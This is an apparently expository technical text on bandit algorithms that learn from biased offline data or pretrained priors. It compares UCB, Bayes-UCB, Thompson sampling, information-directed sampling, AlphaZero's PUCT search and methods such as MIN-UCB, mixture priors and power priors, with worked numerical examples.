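Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, prove that a biased log can do this to an upper-confidence rule. In their example, restated here in rewards, arm 1 always pays 0.5. Arm 2 pays $0.5-\Delta/2$ in the log but $0.5+\Delta/2$ once the agent starts to act. There is no noise, and each of the $n_0$ logged examples shows the payoffs of both arms. The agent doesn't pull arm 2 until at least

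$$e^{\Delta^2 n_0/16}-1$$

rounds have passed. With $\Delta=0.2$, that is about 150 rounds for 2,000 logged examples, 22,000 rounds for 4,000, and 485 million for 8,000. With 4,000 examples, the agent loses about 2,200 before it first tries the better arm. The same rule without the log would lose about 190 over those rounds. If the log were accurate, the warm-started rule would lose nothing.

UCB1's guarantee depends on the margin being wide enough to cover the difference between an arm's average and its true mean. Biased samples move the average and also narrow the margin, so the index can stay below the true mean for a very long time. (An algorithm called MIN-UCB avoids this when someone can supply a limit on the log's bias.)

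### Taking a high quantile of the posterior

Bayes-UCB, which Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses a quantile of the agent's posterior as each arm's upper value. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the rule as pulling the arm whose posterior over mean reward has the highest quantile of order $1-\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is of order $1/t$. If $\beta_t = 1/t$, then at round 100 the agent compares the values that each arm's mean reward has a 1% chance of exceeding. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) analyses a version that adds a width to the posterior mean, whereas UCB1 adds its margin to the average of the data.

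In the two-arm example, B's quantile exceeds 0.5 exactly when the posterior probability that B beats A is at least $1/t$. Under Beta(4,16) that probability is 1 in 452, so Bayes-UCB first pulls B at round 452. Thompson sampling pulls B with that same probability each round, so its average wait is also 452 rounds.

The methods differ in how much the wait before first trying B varies from run to run. Over a horizon of 400 rounds, Bayes-UCB never tries B, while Thompson sampling tries it in 59% of runs. Over 1,000 rounds, Bayes-UCB always tries B, and Thompson sampling tries it in about eight runs in nine.

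Bayes-UCB also has lower expected regret than Thompson sampling in this example. Let $p_n$ be the probability that B beats A after $n$ pulls of B. Thompson sampling waits about $1/p_n$ rounds after each pull of B before pulling it again, so its waits add up. Bayes-UCB needs only $t\ge 1/p_n$, and $t$ includes the rounds it has already waited. For example, if the first pull of B fails, $1/p_1$ is 776. Thompson sampling then waits another 776 rounds on average, but Bayes-UCB pulls B again at round 776, about 320 rounds after the first pull. Over an unlimited horizon, Bayes-UCB therefore pulls A about as many times as the largest value of $1/p_n$, while Thompson sampling pulls it about as many times as the sum of these values. Thompson sampling's expected regret here is a little over 500. Bayes-UCB's regret is at least 45 and always less than Thompson sampling's average regret given the same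 results from B.

Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, proves that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB achieves the best possible logarithmic regret in any fixed environment. The proof covers a broad family of reward distributions, including yes-or-no rewards, and every prior that treats the arms as independent and has a positive density over the whole range of possible means. Beta(4,16) qualifies, but a uniform prior between 0 and 0.4 does not. Thompson sampling was also known to be optimal for these distributions, but only with specific priors.

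The proof uses a bolder rule than the $1/t$ version. The agent pulls every arm once at the start, and the quantile is of order

$$1-\frac{1}{t(\ln t)^c},\qquad c\ge 7$$

With $c=7$ and the Beta(4,16) prior, the agent would pull B a second time by round 8, whatever the first result was. The power of the logarithm does not affect the leading term of the regret bound, but in the two-arm example it removes nearly all of the wait.

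In Kaufmann's simulations, Bayes-UCB performed about as well as Thompson sampling, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

### Prior strength and the choice of rule

The table gives the approximate round at which each rule first pulls B, for priors that all have mean 0.2 but differ in strength. Bayes-UCB uses the $1-1/t$ quantile, and the figures for Thompson sampling are averages.

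| Prior strength | UCB1 with counted samples | Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 452 |
| 40 | 7 | 28,500 |
| 100 | 90 | 4.6 billion |
| 2,000 | $e^{90}$ | $e^{390}$ |

The wait grows exponentially with the prior's strength under every rule. UCB1 is less affected because its margin is sized for rewards with a variance of 1, and a yes-or-no reward has a variance of at most 0.25. Switching from Bayes-UCB to UCB1 shortens the wait about as much as dividing the prior's strength by four to seven.

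A designer can easily misjudge the strength of a pretrained prior by much more than that. For example, they might count every click in last year's logs as a fresh observation when the logs are worth only about 20. All three methods find B within a few thousand rounds at a prior strength of 20, but none of them ever finds it at 2,000, so switching methods would not fix this error.

### A learned policy in AlphaZero's search

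AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses a prior over actions. Before each move, it simulates many ways the game might continue. At every position $s$ in a simulation it picks a move $a$, so each move is an arm and each simulation is a pull. The prior is a probability $P(s,a)$ that a neural network assigns to each move. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, trains these probabilities to predict the moves that its search chooses.

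*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) attributes the selection rule, called PUCT, to a 2011 paper by Rosin and a 2017 refinement by Silver and colleagues. The program picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that the search has found for the move and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, uses constants that make $c$ start at 1.25 and rise slowly with the number of simulations. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the prior pulls the search towards promising moves, and the visit count pushes it towards moves it has not yet explored.

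For example, suppose a position has two moves, A with a value of 0.5 and B with a value of 0.6. The network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the search gives untried moves a value of 0. With MuZero's constants, the search first tries B after about 100 simulations. If the network had given B a probability of 0.005, the search would first try it after about 5,000. A program that runs 50 simulations per move would not try B in either case, so it would play A, the move with the higher prior probability.

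Once the search knows the value of both moves, the prior's influence shrinks at a predictable rate. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits approximately solve an optimisation problem. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes the problem as choosing the distribution $y$ over moves that maximises

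$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,y)$$

where $C$ is the exploration constant and $N$ is the number of simulations at the position. The second term is a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. With $C=1.25$ in the example, the best distribution gives B 15% of the visits after 100 simulations, 64% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000.

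The constant has the same role as the strength of a Beta prior. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that a very large constant reproduces the network's policy and a constant near zero makes the search greedy. The paper aims for human-like play, so it uses a policy learned from human games both as a first guess for the search to correct and as something to stay close to.

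A move with a probability of exactly zero gets no bonus, however many simulations the program runs. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), MuZero adds a little random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position to encourage more exploration there. PUCT also doesn't account for how much a move's simulated values vary. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) derives rules that do, and reports that they match or outperform the originals without extra computation.

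A wrong prior does less harm in game search than in a bandit, where each wasted pull loses reward. A wasted simulation uses only computing time, and the prior's error affects the game only if it remains when the simulations run out.

### From upper-confidence bounds to Thompson sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, introduced a proof that bounds Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret by splitting the expected loss in a round into two terms: how far the best arm's true mean exceeds its upper bound, and how far the pulled arm's upper bound exceeds its true mean. They showed that the same two terms limit the loss of an agent that pulls the arm with the highest upper bound. Most of a proof that the terms are small for an upper-confidence method therefore also works for Thompson sampling.

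With $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy obtain a bound of

$$2\min(K,T)+4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)}$$

The bound holds for any prior, including one in which a result on one arm changes beliefs about others. The argument also covers problems with infinitely many actions. Bubeck and Liu later removed the logarithm from the bound.

An upper-confidence method's regret depends on the bounds its designer chose, and loose bounds make it explore too much. The regret analysis of Thompson sampling works with any bounds, so its Bayesian regret is at most what the best choice of bounds would guarantee. Russo and Van Roy think this is probably why Thompson sampling beat several recent upper-confidence algorithms in their simulations. They add that a simple and efficient upper-confidence method may still be preferable where one exists.

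Thompson sampling can also take much less computation. If the possible actions are all the points in a region with flat sides and reward is linear, finding the best action under a sampled hypothesis is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Finding the action with the highest upper bound is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. With a prior stored in a sequence model, Thompson sampling needs one completed row of generated outcomes per arm. At round 1,000, Bayes-UCB needs the value that an arm exceeds with probability 0.1%, and estimating that takes thousands of rows.

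The argument covers Thompson sampling only if the agent's prior is right, whereas an upper-confidence method that computes its bounds from online data alone keeps its guarantee in every environment. Russo and Van Roy do give a result for a wrong prior. If the truth comes from a distribution $\mu$ and the agent assumes $\tilde\mu$, the agent's regret is at most the regret it would have if $\tilde\mu$ were right, multiplied by the largest value of

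$$\frac{d\mu}{d\tilde\mu}(\theta)$$

which is the ratio of the true density to the assumed one. An agent that gives 1% to a hypothesis that is true half the time has up to 50 times the regret. But if arms like B really follow Beta(12,8) and the agent assumes Beta(4,16), the ratio grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1, and the bound is infinite.

### Paying for information

Thompson sampling only pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis that is possible under the posterior. Upper-confidence methods usually favour arms that could turn out to be best. Neither method pulls an arm known to be suboptimal just to gain information.

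Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy also developed, makes that trade explicit. For each action, let $\Delta$ be its expected regret this round under the agent's beliefs, and let $g$ be the amount of information, in nats, that its result is expected to give about the unknown quantity. The agent picks the action with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{g+\eta}$$

where $\eta\ge 0$ is a constant that the designer sets. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studies this rule for agents that start from offline data.

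One of Chen's experiments has three actions and two possible modes. A default action gives a reward of 1 in both modes. A second action gives 0.2 in the common mode and 2 in the rare one. A probe gives 0.85 in the common mode and 1.85 in the rare one, 0.15 less than the best action in each, so its result reveals the mode. After 1,000 offline observations, the rare mode has a probability of 0.0066. Over 500 rounds, the average regret was 3.31 for both the greedy policy and an upper-confidence rule, 1.79 for Thompson sampling, and 0.15 for information-directed sampling with $\eta=0$.

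The greedy policy never leaves the default action, so its expected regret is the probability of the rare mode times a loss of 1 per round for 500 rounds. The upper-confidence rule does the same, because its margin is proportional to the posterior standard deviation, which is small when the mode is nearly certain. Thompson sampling identifies the mode by trying the second action when it samples the rare mode, and that trial usually loses 0.8. Information-directed sampling identifies the mode by using the probe once.

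The result depends heavily on $\eta$. The default action has a tiny expected regret but gives no information, so with $\eta=0$ its score is infinite and the agent can't choose it. With $\eta=0.01$, its score is about 0.004 and the probe's is about 0.45, so the agent takes the default action forever. Chen's results confirm this, with a regret of 3.31 for every positive $\eta$ tested in this case. The rule with $\eta=0$ also doesn't depend on the horizon. It would choose the probe even if the rare mode had a probability of one in a million, although over 500 rounds the probe lowers total expected regret only if that probability is above 0.0003.

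The same weakness appears in the two-arm example. Arm A gives no information, and its expected regret is always slightly positive because B might be better. With $\eta=0$, an agent that must choose a single action therefore pulls B in every round, and would continue to even if B's true mean reward were 0.2. With $\eta=0.5$, it pulls A forever. The standard form of the rule lets the agent randomise between actions, and with $\eta=0$ it would then pull B about once in 3,900 rounds, which is less often than Thompson sampling does.

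### A biased warm start

Chen also tested the methods on a contextual bandit with a biased warm start. The reward is a weighted sum of 128 features of the situation and the action, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The offline data come from a policy whose weights differ substantially from the true ones, which shifts the agent's starting beliefs towards that policy's preferences. All four methods start from the same beliefs and update them in the same way, so they differ only in how they choose actions. Chen averaged each method's results over 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives total regret, with the spread across runs, for three offline dataset sizes $N$.

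| $N$ | Greedy | Upper-confidence | Thompson sampling | Information-directed ($\eta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.85 ± 34.83 | 4.80 ± 1.37 | 10.64 ± 1.52 | 3.57 ± 1.67 |
| 50 | 18.90 ± 26.91 | 1.94 ± 1.02 | 4.73 ± 0.76 | 1.67 ± 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.88 ± 2.08 | 0.113 ± 0.33 | 0.445 ± 0.52 | 0.641 ± 1.95 |

The greedy policy did worst in every row and its results varied greatly, as expected of an agent that either starts with a good action or gets stuck on a bad one. The upper-confidence rule had between a quarter and a half of Thompson sampling's regret at every size.

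Information-directed sampling's lead over the upper-confidence rule is less secure. At $N=50$ the gap of 0.27 is much smaller than the spread between runs. Also, $\eta=0.5$ was the best of five settings for the two smaller datasets. With $\eta=0$, the method did worse than the upper-confidence rule at both $N=20$ and $N=50$, with regrets of 7.29 and 2.51.

The shared update rule may have hurt Thompson sampling in particular. It assumes a noise variance of 1, while the true variance is 0.0025, so it gives each observation far too little weight and the posterior stays too wide. A greedy agent uses only the posterior mean, but Thompson sampling explores more when the posterior is wider, and 200 rounds give it little time to recover the lost reward.

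### Thousands of arms

Learned priors are most useful when there are too many arms to test. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, simulated this case with 20 to 2,000 arms over 50,000 rounds and averaged the results over 60 runs. They drew each arm's true mean uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave the agent a separate Beta prior of strength 4 for each arm. The prior's mean equalled the arm's true mean in the accurate version, while the noisy version added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large for means between 0 and 1.

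They compared Thompson sampling with two rules that ignore uncertainty. Prior-Greedy pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. Prior-ASG picks arms at random, with probabilities that favour high posterior means more strongly over time.

| Arms | Prior | Prior-Greedy | Prior-ASG | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Accurate | 156 | 77 | 908 |
| 2,000 | Noisy | 177 | 174 | 1,166 |
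| 20 | Noisy | – | 588 | 123 |

With 2,000 arms, even a noisy ranking puts some excellent arms near the top, and an arm that performs poorly has many good replacements. The greedy rules drop it, try another, and stop exploring once they find an arm that keeps giving high rewards. Thompson sampling keeps testing new arms for much longer. An untested arm with a prior mean of 0.9 has the prior Beta(3.6, 0.4), and its draws exceed 0.99 about 29% of the time. With a couple of hundred such arms, dozens of them beat a proven arm's draw in every early round.

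With 20 arms, there may be only one very good arm, and a noisy prior can rank it low. Prior-ASG's random exploration then selects that arm too rarely, while Thompson sampling returns to it because its posterior is wider.

The test with the accurate prior favors the greedy rules. The prior's means are exactly right, but its strength of 4 represents them as very uncertain. Thompson sampling responds to that uncertainty and incurs regret from unnecessary exploration, while the greedy rules ignore it. The noisy prior is a more realistic test, and there the greedy rules still had less than a sixth of Thompson sampling's regret at 2,000 arms.

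Overman and Bayati also ran UCB1, which ignores the prior, and its regret was roughly ten times that of every other method. With 50,000 rounds and 2,000 arms, each arm gets 25 pulls on average, and after 25 pulls UCB1's confidence margin is still about 1, as wide as the range of possible rewards. They did not test a rule such as Bayes-UCB that combines an upper bound with the same priors, so the study doesn't show whether Thompson sampling's losses at 2,000 arms come from its random draws or from exploring a wide prior at all.

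## Can an agent gain from a good prior without losing from a bad one?

Ideally, an agent would use its prior when the prior is accurate, ignore it otherwise, and never do worse than an agent with no prior. No algorithm can guarantee this from offline data alone, because two environments can produce the same offline data but have different best arms.

### Two environments with the same log

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove this with a pair of two-arm problems. Their argument also works with yes-or-no rewards. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.5. Arm B has a mean of 0.4 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. In both, the agent starts with a log from when B's mean was 0.4, so the log is accurate in the first environment and misleading in the second. Suppose a policy trusts the log and, in the first environment, pulls B only ten times on average in a million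 rounds, so its regret there is 1.

1. The log has the same distribution in both environments, so even an endless log gives no evidence about which one the agent is in.
2. Only new pulls of B give such evidence. Each one gives 0.081 nats on average, so ten pulls give 0.81.
3. That is too little to tell the environments apart reliably. In the first environment, the policy almost always pulls A in most rounds. By a standard inequality, it must then do the same in the second environment with a probability of at least $e^{-0.81}/2$, or 22%.
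4. In the second environment, every pull of A loses 0.1. A run that mostly pulls A loses at least 50,000, so the expected regret is at least 11,000.

Thompson sampling from a uniform prior, which ignores the log, has regret of at most about 70 in either environment. The policy that trusts the log therefore has about 70 less regret when the log is right and at least 11,000 more when it is wrong. Trusting the log still lowers regret on average if the log is misleading in well under 1% of cases.

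Cheung and Lyu state the general result for normal rewards. If the gap between the arms is $T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, then UCB1 has regret of order $T^{\beta}\ln T$. Any policy that improves on this by a factor of $T^{\varepsilon}$ when the log is accurate has regret of order at least $T^{1-\beta}$, which is more than $\sqrt T$, in another environment with the same log. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2025) proves a similar limit for a firm that uses old sales data to help set prices. If the firm doesn't know how far off the old data are, its worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the same as with no old data.

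### The price of favouring one arm

A prior that favours one arm has a similar cost even when there is no log. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, works out this cost up to constant factors. Let $R_i$ be an algorithm's worst-case regret over all environments in which arm $i$ is the best. Leaving out constants, every algorithm must satisfy

$$R_i\ \ge\ \sum_{k\ne i}\frac{T}{R_k}$$

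for every arm $i$, unless $R_i$ is already close to the maximum of $T$. The combinations that just satisfy these conditions form the Pareto frontier, where a better guarantee for one arm always means a worse one for another.

To see why, suppose that arm 1 is the favourite and that arm $k$ may be better by a small gap $\epsilon$, equal to a few times $R_k/T$. To keep its regret at $R_k$ when arm $k$ is better, the algorithm has to end up pulling arm $k$ in most rounds. It needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ observations of arm $k$ to detect the gap. It can't tell beforehand whether arm $k$ is better, so it also has to make these pulls when arm 1 is the best, and each then adds about $\epsilon$ to the regret. Each arm other than the favourite therefore adds about $1/\epsilon$ in total, which is of order $T/R_k$.

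With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that treats all arms alike can keep every $R_i$ near 300. An algorithm that cuts the regret for one favoured arm to 100 must have regret of at least 900 for some other arm. If the favoured arm's regret is cut to 10, the regret for some other arm must be at least 9,000, which is nearly the maximum.

The loss arises because the agent sees only the chosen arm's reward. If it saw every arm's reward each round, an algorithm that gives arm $i$ a prior weight of $\rho_i$ would have regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\rho_i)}$ against that arm. Putting a weight of 0.99 on the favourite and spreading the rest evenly would give a regret of about 10 against the favourite and about 260 against each of the others.

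Lattimore also gives an upper-confidence rule that reaches the frontier. It subtracts from each arm's index the loss per round that the designer would accept if that arm were best.

For two arms, the frontier is $R_1R_2\ge T$. Thompson sampling is on it in the two-hypothesis problem that Liu and Li analysed, where its regret rates when the favoured hypothesis is true and when it is false multiply to $T$. Another algorithm could therefore improve on this trade-off only by a constant factor. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies how an agent can have low regret in benign environments and some protection in all others. It shows that both guarantees are possible, up to logarithmic factors, if the two regret bounds multiply to at least the number of actions times $T$.

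### What a bound on the bias buys

An agent can escape these limits if it has some knowledge of how wrong its offline data could be. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes a number $V$ for each arm and assumes that the arm's mean in the log is within $V$ of its true mean. Suppose that the log has $s$ observations of an arm with an average of $m$, and that the agent has since pulled the arm $n$ times and seen $k$ successes. With $K$ arms and $L=2\ln(4Kt^3)$, MIN-UCB computes two indices in round $t$:

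$$\text{online}=\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}},\qquad \text{combined}=\frac{sm+k}{s+n}+\sqrt{\frac{L}{s+n}}+\frac{s}{s+n}V$$

The agent takes the smaller of the ordinary upper-confidence index and the combined index for each arm, then pulls the arm with the highest result. The last term of the combined index allows for the largest possible bias. If $V$ is valid, both indices are above the arm's true mean with high probability, so the smaller one is too. The agent therefore keeps the guarantee of the ordinary upper-confidence rule and gains whenever the combined index is lower.

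For example, suppose the log has 2,000 observations of arm B with an average of 0.2, but B's true mean is 0.6. A naive warm start would not try B within any realistic horizon. With $V=0.4$, the combined index starts above 0.6, so the agent immediately prefers B to A. With $V=0.1$, which is too small, the index doesn't reach 0.5 until about round 300,000.

Cheung and Lyu show exactly when offline data help. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between an arm and the best one, and let

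$$\omega = V + (\text{mean in the log}-\text{true mean})$$

The log reduces the bound on the number of times the agent pulls this arm by $s\,(1-\omega/\Delta)^2$. If $\omega\ge\Delta$, the log doesn't help, and the regret is that of ordinary UCB. With a gap of 0.3, 100 logged observations and $V=0.1$, an accurate log reduces the bound by 44 pulls. The reduction is 11 if the log's mean is 0.1 too high, and 100 if it is 0.1 too low, because an error in that direction makes a poor arm look worse. With $V=0.3$, even an accurate log doesn't reduce the bound, because the agent still allows for a possible bias.

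Their lower bound nearly matches these reductions in regret, so no algorithm could do much better. The worst-case guarantee improves only if $V$ is below roughly $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is about 0.03 for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. An agent can't safely learn $V$ from its online results, because that would contradict the impossibility result. Cheung and Lyu suggest estimating it from outside the current problem, for example by cross-validation on other data. A news site could measure its model's prediction errors on past articles, but the typical error would be too small to use as $V$, because MIN-UCB needs a limit that holds for every arm.

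Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to pricing, where a bias of $V$ reduces revenue by about $V^2$ per round, because a price slightly off the best one loses little. In their simulations over 1,000 rounds, a method with $V$ set 10% above the true bias clearly beat both purely online methods and methods that treated the old data as unbiased. With $V$ set ten times too high, it did about as well as a purely online upper-confidence rule.

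Taking the smaller of two values doesn't work for Thompson sampling. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a draw from a posterior can fall on either side of the true mean, so the smaller of two draws can make the best arm look poor, and the larger can make a poor arm look good. For each arm, the paper's algorithm uses the median of three values: the average of the online rewards, a draw from a posterior based on online data alone, and a draw from a posterior that also includes the log. If the online average for B is 0.6, the online draw is 0.7 and the combined draw is 0.3, the agent uses 0.6. When the log is badly biased, the combined draw is usually the highest or lowest of the three, so the agent doesn't use it.

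The algorithm also needs $V$, and it adds a bias correction to the combined posterior. Without this correction, if the log makes the best arm look worse than it is and a few early rewards are unluckily low, the agent could avoid that arm for a very long time.

Li and colleagues tested the median rule on ten arms over 10,000 rounds. The best arm had a true mean of 0.8 and the others 0.5, but in the base version of the biased log, that arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.6. The median rule had the lowest regret in every test with a biased log. When the log was accurate, large and evenly spread, methods that relied fully on it had no regret, while the median rule had a small regret because it needs some online results first.

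### Mixture priors

The remaining methods don't need a bound on the bias, so they all give up something when the prior is right. The simplest is to add a flat component to the prior. For arm B, take

$$0.8\ \text{Beta}(4,16)+0.2\ \text{Beta}(1,1)$$

The flat part gives B a 50% chance of beating A, so the mixture gives B a chance of $0.8\times0.0022+0.2\times0.5=0.102$. Thompson sampling then takes about 10 rounds on average to first try B, instead of 452.

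Bayes' rule also updates the weights. If B succeeds in 6 of its first 10 pulls, the flat part's weight rises from 0.20 to about 0.58, because that result has a probability of 9.1% under the flat part and 1.6% under the informative part. The agent then pulls B in about 44% of rounds, compared with 3% if it had started from Beta(4,16) alone.

If B's mean really is 0.2, Thompson sampling with the mixture pulls B roughly eight times in 1,000 rounds instead of about twice, and loses about 2.5 in reward instead of less than 1. This extra loss is small compared with the loss of nearly 100 that the mixture protects against.

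Statisticians use such priors in medical research, where the informative part comes from earlier control groups. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as a 20% chance that the old and new data conflict. *WOW* (2025) reviews newer versions that set the weight by measuring the conflict, and warns that they can still rely too much on the old data.

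*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) notes that the vague part can also be too wide, which increases the weight of the informative part, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. Suppose the informative part is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data average 3 with a standard error of 0.5. If the vague part has a standard deviation of 10, its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.49. If its standard deviation is 1,000, its weight instead falls from 0.20 to 0.01, because it spreads its probability so widely that it gives almost none to values near the data.

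### Heavy-tailed priors

A prior with heavy tails, such as a Student-t distribution, has a similar effect without a separate component. Suppose the prior has centre 0 and scale 1, and the average of the data is 10, with a variance of 0.1. A normal prior pulls the estimate down to 9.09, while a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom leaves it at about 9.96. As the data move further from the prior's centre, the pull of a normal prior grows in proportion to the distance, while the pull of a Student-t prior eventually shrinks. When the prior and the data roughly agree, the two priors give similar estimates.

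Heavy tails also make the first pull of B come much sooner. If the prior for B is normal with the same mean (0.2) and standard deviation (0.087) as Beta(4,16), Thompson sampling first tries B after about 3,400 rounds on average. With a Student-t prior of the same centre and scale and three degrees of freedom, the average is about 48 rounds. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, it is 11.

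If the prior is right, heavy tails waste pulls on extra draws from the tail. The posterior also has no simple formula, so the agent must compute it numerically. The heavy tails have to be on the reward itself. In Linero's example, a heavy-tailed prior on the prior's strength let a wrong guess take over completely.

### Discounting the offline data

If a log comes from a somewhat different population, an agent can count each logged observation as less than one. The power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the offline data $D_0$ to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

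$$p(\theta\mid D_0,\gamma)\ \propto\ p_0(\theta)\,p(D_0\mid\theta)^{\gamma}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior before seeing the log, usually a flat one. With normal data, the discount multiplies the variance of the prior by $1/\gamma$. With a flat $p_0$ and a log of 3 successes and 15 failures for B, the discounted prior is Beta$(1+3\gamma,\ 1+15\gamma)$. Tempering instead discounts the online data, which makes the prior stronger.

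| Discount $\gamma$ | Prior for B | Observations needed to reach 0.5 | Average wait for the first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(4,16) | 60 | 452 rounds |
| 2/3 | Beta(3,11) | 40 | 89 rounds |
| 1/3 | Beta(2,6) | 20 | 16 rounds |
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0 | 2 rounds |

A modest discount removes most of the delay and keeps most of the information. A fixed discount on a large log can still leave a very strong prior, though, since a tenth of 20,000 observations is 2,000. Capping the prior's strength works better in that case. With a prior mean of 0.2 and a cap of 10 observations, Thompson sampling first tries B after about 51 rounds on average, however long the log is. But the agent then ignores nearly all of a large log, even if the log is accurate.

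The choice of $\gamma$ can decide the outcome of a study. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of botox for leg spasticity. The estimated effect was 0.20 in adults and 0.10 in children, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. Full pooling gives an effect of 0.15 in children and a 98.3% probability that it is above zero, which passes the usual threshold of 97.5%. With $\gamma=0.5$, the estimate is 0.13 and the probability is 94.9%, which doesn't pass.

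Fauvel and colleagues used simulations based on six case studies to compare more than a dozen ways of borrowing from an earlier trial. Borrowing reduced the estimation error when the treatment effects in the earlier and new trials agreed, and the benefit shrank as the difference between them grew. No method was best on every measure. A fixed discount did well on estimation error, although it stays the same however much the trials disagree. Commensurate priors gave the best balance across the measures. They treat the two effects as separate but related and use the data to estimate how close they are.

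This evidence applies only partly to an agent that chooses its own data. A trial assigns patients to the new treatment whatever the old results were, so a method that responds to conflict between the prior and the data always has data to use. If an agent's prior keeps it from pulling arm B, the method has no data from that arm. A mixture, a heavy tail or a discount helps because it changes the probability of the first pull of arm B.

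### Tests and forced exploration

An agent can also test whether its online results conflict with the prior and discard the prior if they do. Medical statisticians call one version test-then-pool. Fauvel and colleagues found that it often performed poorly, probably in part because small samples give the test little power. Under Beta(4,16), the probability of at least 6 successes in 10 pulls of B is 2.2%, so 6 successes would lead the agent to reject the prior at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Thompson sampling also takes about 3,000 rounds on average to pull B ten times.

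To get the data sooner, the agent has to explore more than its prior warrants. If it pulls B in 1% of rounds regardless of its beliefs, it collects 60 observations in about 6,000 rounds. If B's mean really is 0.2, this exploration loses 3 in reward per 1,000 rounds for as long as it continues.

Zhang and colleagues study a firm that doesn't know the bias of its old sales data, and combine forced exploration with a test of that data. For the first $T^{\alpha}$ rounds, with $\alpha$ below 1/2, the firm chooses at random between the lowest and highest allowed price. It then compares the demand curve estimated from these rounds with the one from the old data. If the two are close, it sets prices from the old data for all remaining rounds. Otherwise, it discards the old data and runs a purely online algorithm.

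Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about $T^{\alpha}$ if the bias is tiny and at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ whatever the bias. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=1/4$, these are 10 and 1,000, compared with about 100 for a purely online algorithm. The product of the two guarantees is $T$, as on Lattimore's frontier for two arms. The worst case is a moderate bias that is just small enough to pass the test, because the firm then uses slightly wrong prices until the end. In simulations over 5,000 rounds, the method beat the online rule when the bias was small, did worse when it was moderate, and matched it when it was large.

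ARROW-CB, an algorithm from the 2019 paper *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, also needs no bound on the bias. It explores at random in a fixed share of rounds and uses the results to choose how much weight to give the offline data. Cheung and Lyu calculate that ARROW-CB's regret bound for an ordinary bandit is at least of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With ten arms ($K$) and 10,000 rounds ($T$), that is 1,000, whereas an algorithm with no offline data can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 316.

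### Priors that fade on a schedule

Under Bayes' rule, the prior for an arm loses influence only when the agent pulls that arm. A designer can instead make the prior fade as rounds pass. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) does this for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a resource-intensive procedure in as few trials as possible. A typical task is to find a good learning rate for a neural network when each trial means retraining the network.

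The user supplies a distribution $\pi(x)$ over where the best setting $x$ might be. An ordinary method gives each candidate a score $a(x)$, such as the improvement it expects over the best result so far. In trial $n$, πBO picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

where $\beta$ expresses the user's confidence. Suppose that the user considers one setting 100 times as likely to be the best as another, and that $\beta=10$. In trial 10, this multiplies the ratio of the two scores by 100, in trial 50 by 2.5, and in trial 100 by 1.6.

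Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, with expected improvement as the score, the worst-case loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max_x\pi(x)}{\min_x\pi(x)}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the loss of the same method without a prior. The factor goes to 1 as $n$ grows, so the long-run rate of convergence is the same for every prior that is positive everywhere. The bound says little about the early trials, when the exponent is large, and people who tune neural networks often have fewer than 50 trials.

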